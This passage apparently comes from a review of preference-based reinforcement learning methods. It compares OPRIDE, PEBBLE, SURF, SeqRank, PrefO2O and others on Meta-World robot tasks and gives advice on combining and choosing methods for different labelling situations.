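OPRIDE averaged a normalised score of 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative and 30.4 for a method that used disagreement sampling. The choice of questions made the largest difference on a peg-insertion task. When uncertain values were treated the same way, the score was 79.0 with OPRIDE's questions, 13.8 with random questions and 9.7 with disagreement sampling.

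On some tasks, however, the recordings mattered more than the answers. On Push, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but the same learning algorithm scored 57.5 with every reward set to zero. All four competing methods scored below 31, so their learned rewards were worse than no reward. On Sweep, by contrast, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the algorithm with zero rewards scored 29.0. Researchers need to make this comparison with zero rewards on each dataset before crediting a method with learning from ten answers.

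The count of ten answers also doesn't include the effort of making the recordings. The person has to wait between questions because the program retrains its networks after every answer.

### Which methods work together

Researchers have tested several combinations of these methods. SURF adds pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE, and QPA combines cropping with questions about recent behaviour. In experiments, SeqRank's best-so-far questions improved Meta-Reward-Net. PrefO2O combines a pretrained reward model, transferred labels and the PEBBLE loop. Hejna and Sadigh combined pretraining with disagreement sampling, which helped on some tasks, especially Drawer Open, but made no difference on others.

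Other combinations look compatible, but none of these papers tests them. For example, a pretrained reward model could learn from best-so-far questions, or PrefO2O could add a few human answers to its transferred labels. Multiplying the savings from separate experiments could overstate the combined saving. If pretraining cuts the labels to a twentieth and ranking doubles the pairs per answer, the combination may still need more than a fortieth, because the reward model may learn the same easy distinctions from both.

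Some combinations could do harm. QPA limits queries to recent behaviour, but best-so-far comparison may keep showing a clip from much earlier in training. SURF's pseudo-labels could strengthen a wrong assumption from pretraining, like the one on Door Close.

### Choosing a method

For a single new task with no earlier data, pretraining is hard to justify if people have to label the source tasks. For locomotion, PEBBLE with QPA's changes is a reasonable start, since they are easy to make. For manipulation, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net are worth trying when labels are very scarce, but their results vary too much between papers to say which is better. UBP2 is promising if computing power is cheap and the robot's state is known precisely. If good recordings already exist, OPRIDE or LiRE can use them without further interaction with the environment.

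For a family of tasks, the choice of method depends on where the labels for the old tasks come from. Few-shot preference learning makes sense if reward functions or trained policies can label the old tasks automatically. If people have labelled only a few hundred pairs, PrefO2O is the better choice, but it should be combined with a few human answers on the new task to check for reversed preferences.

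If one careful user gives all the answers, the program can build on them, so SeqRank's comparisons with the best clip so far or LiRE's ranked lists can help. Ratings are worth considering if the user finds it tiring to watch two clips for every answer.

With many users, independent pairs are simplest because people can label them in parallel. If the program infers labels, it should infer them from one person's answers at a time, because majority preferences can be circular. People may also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 7. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate reward model for each participant, but each participant then had to supply enough ratings to train one.
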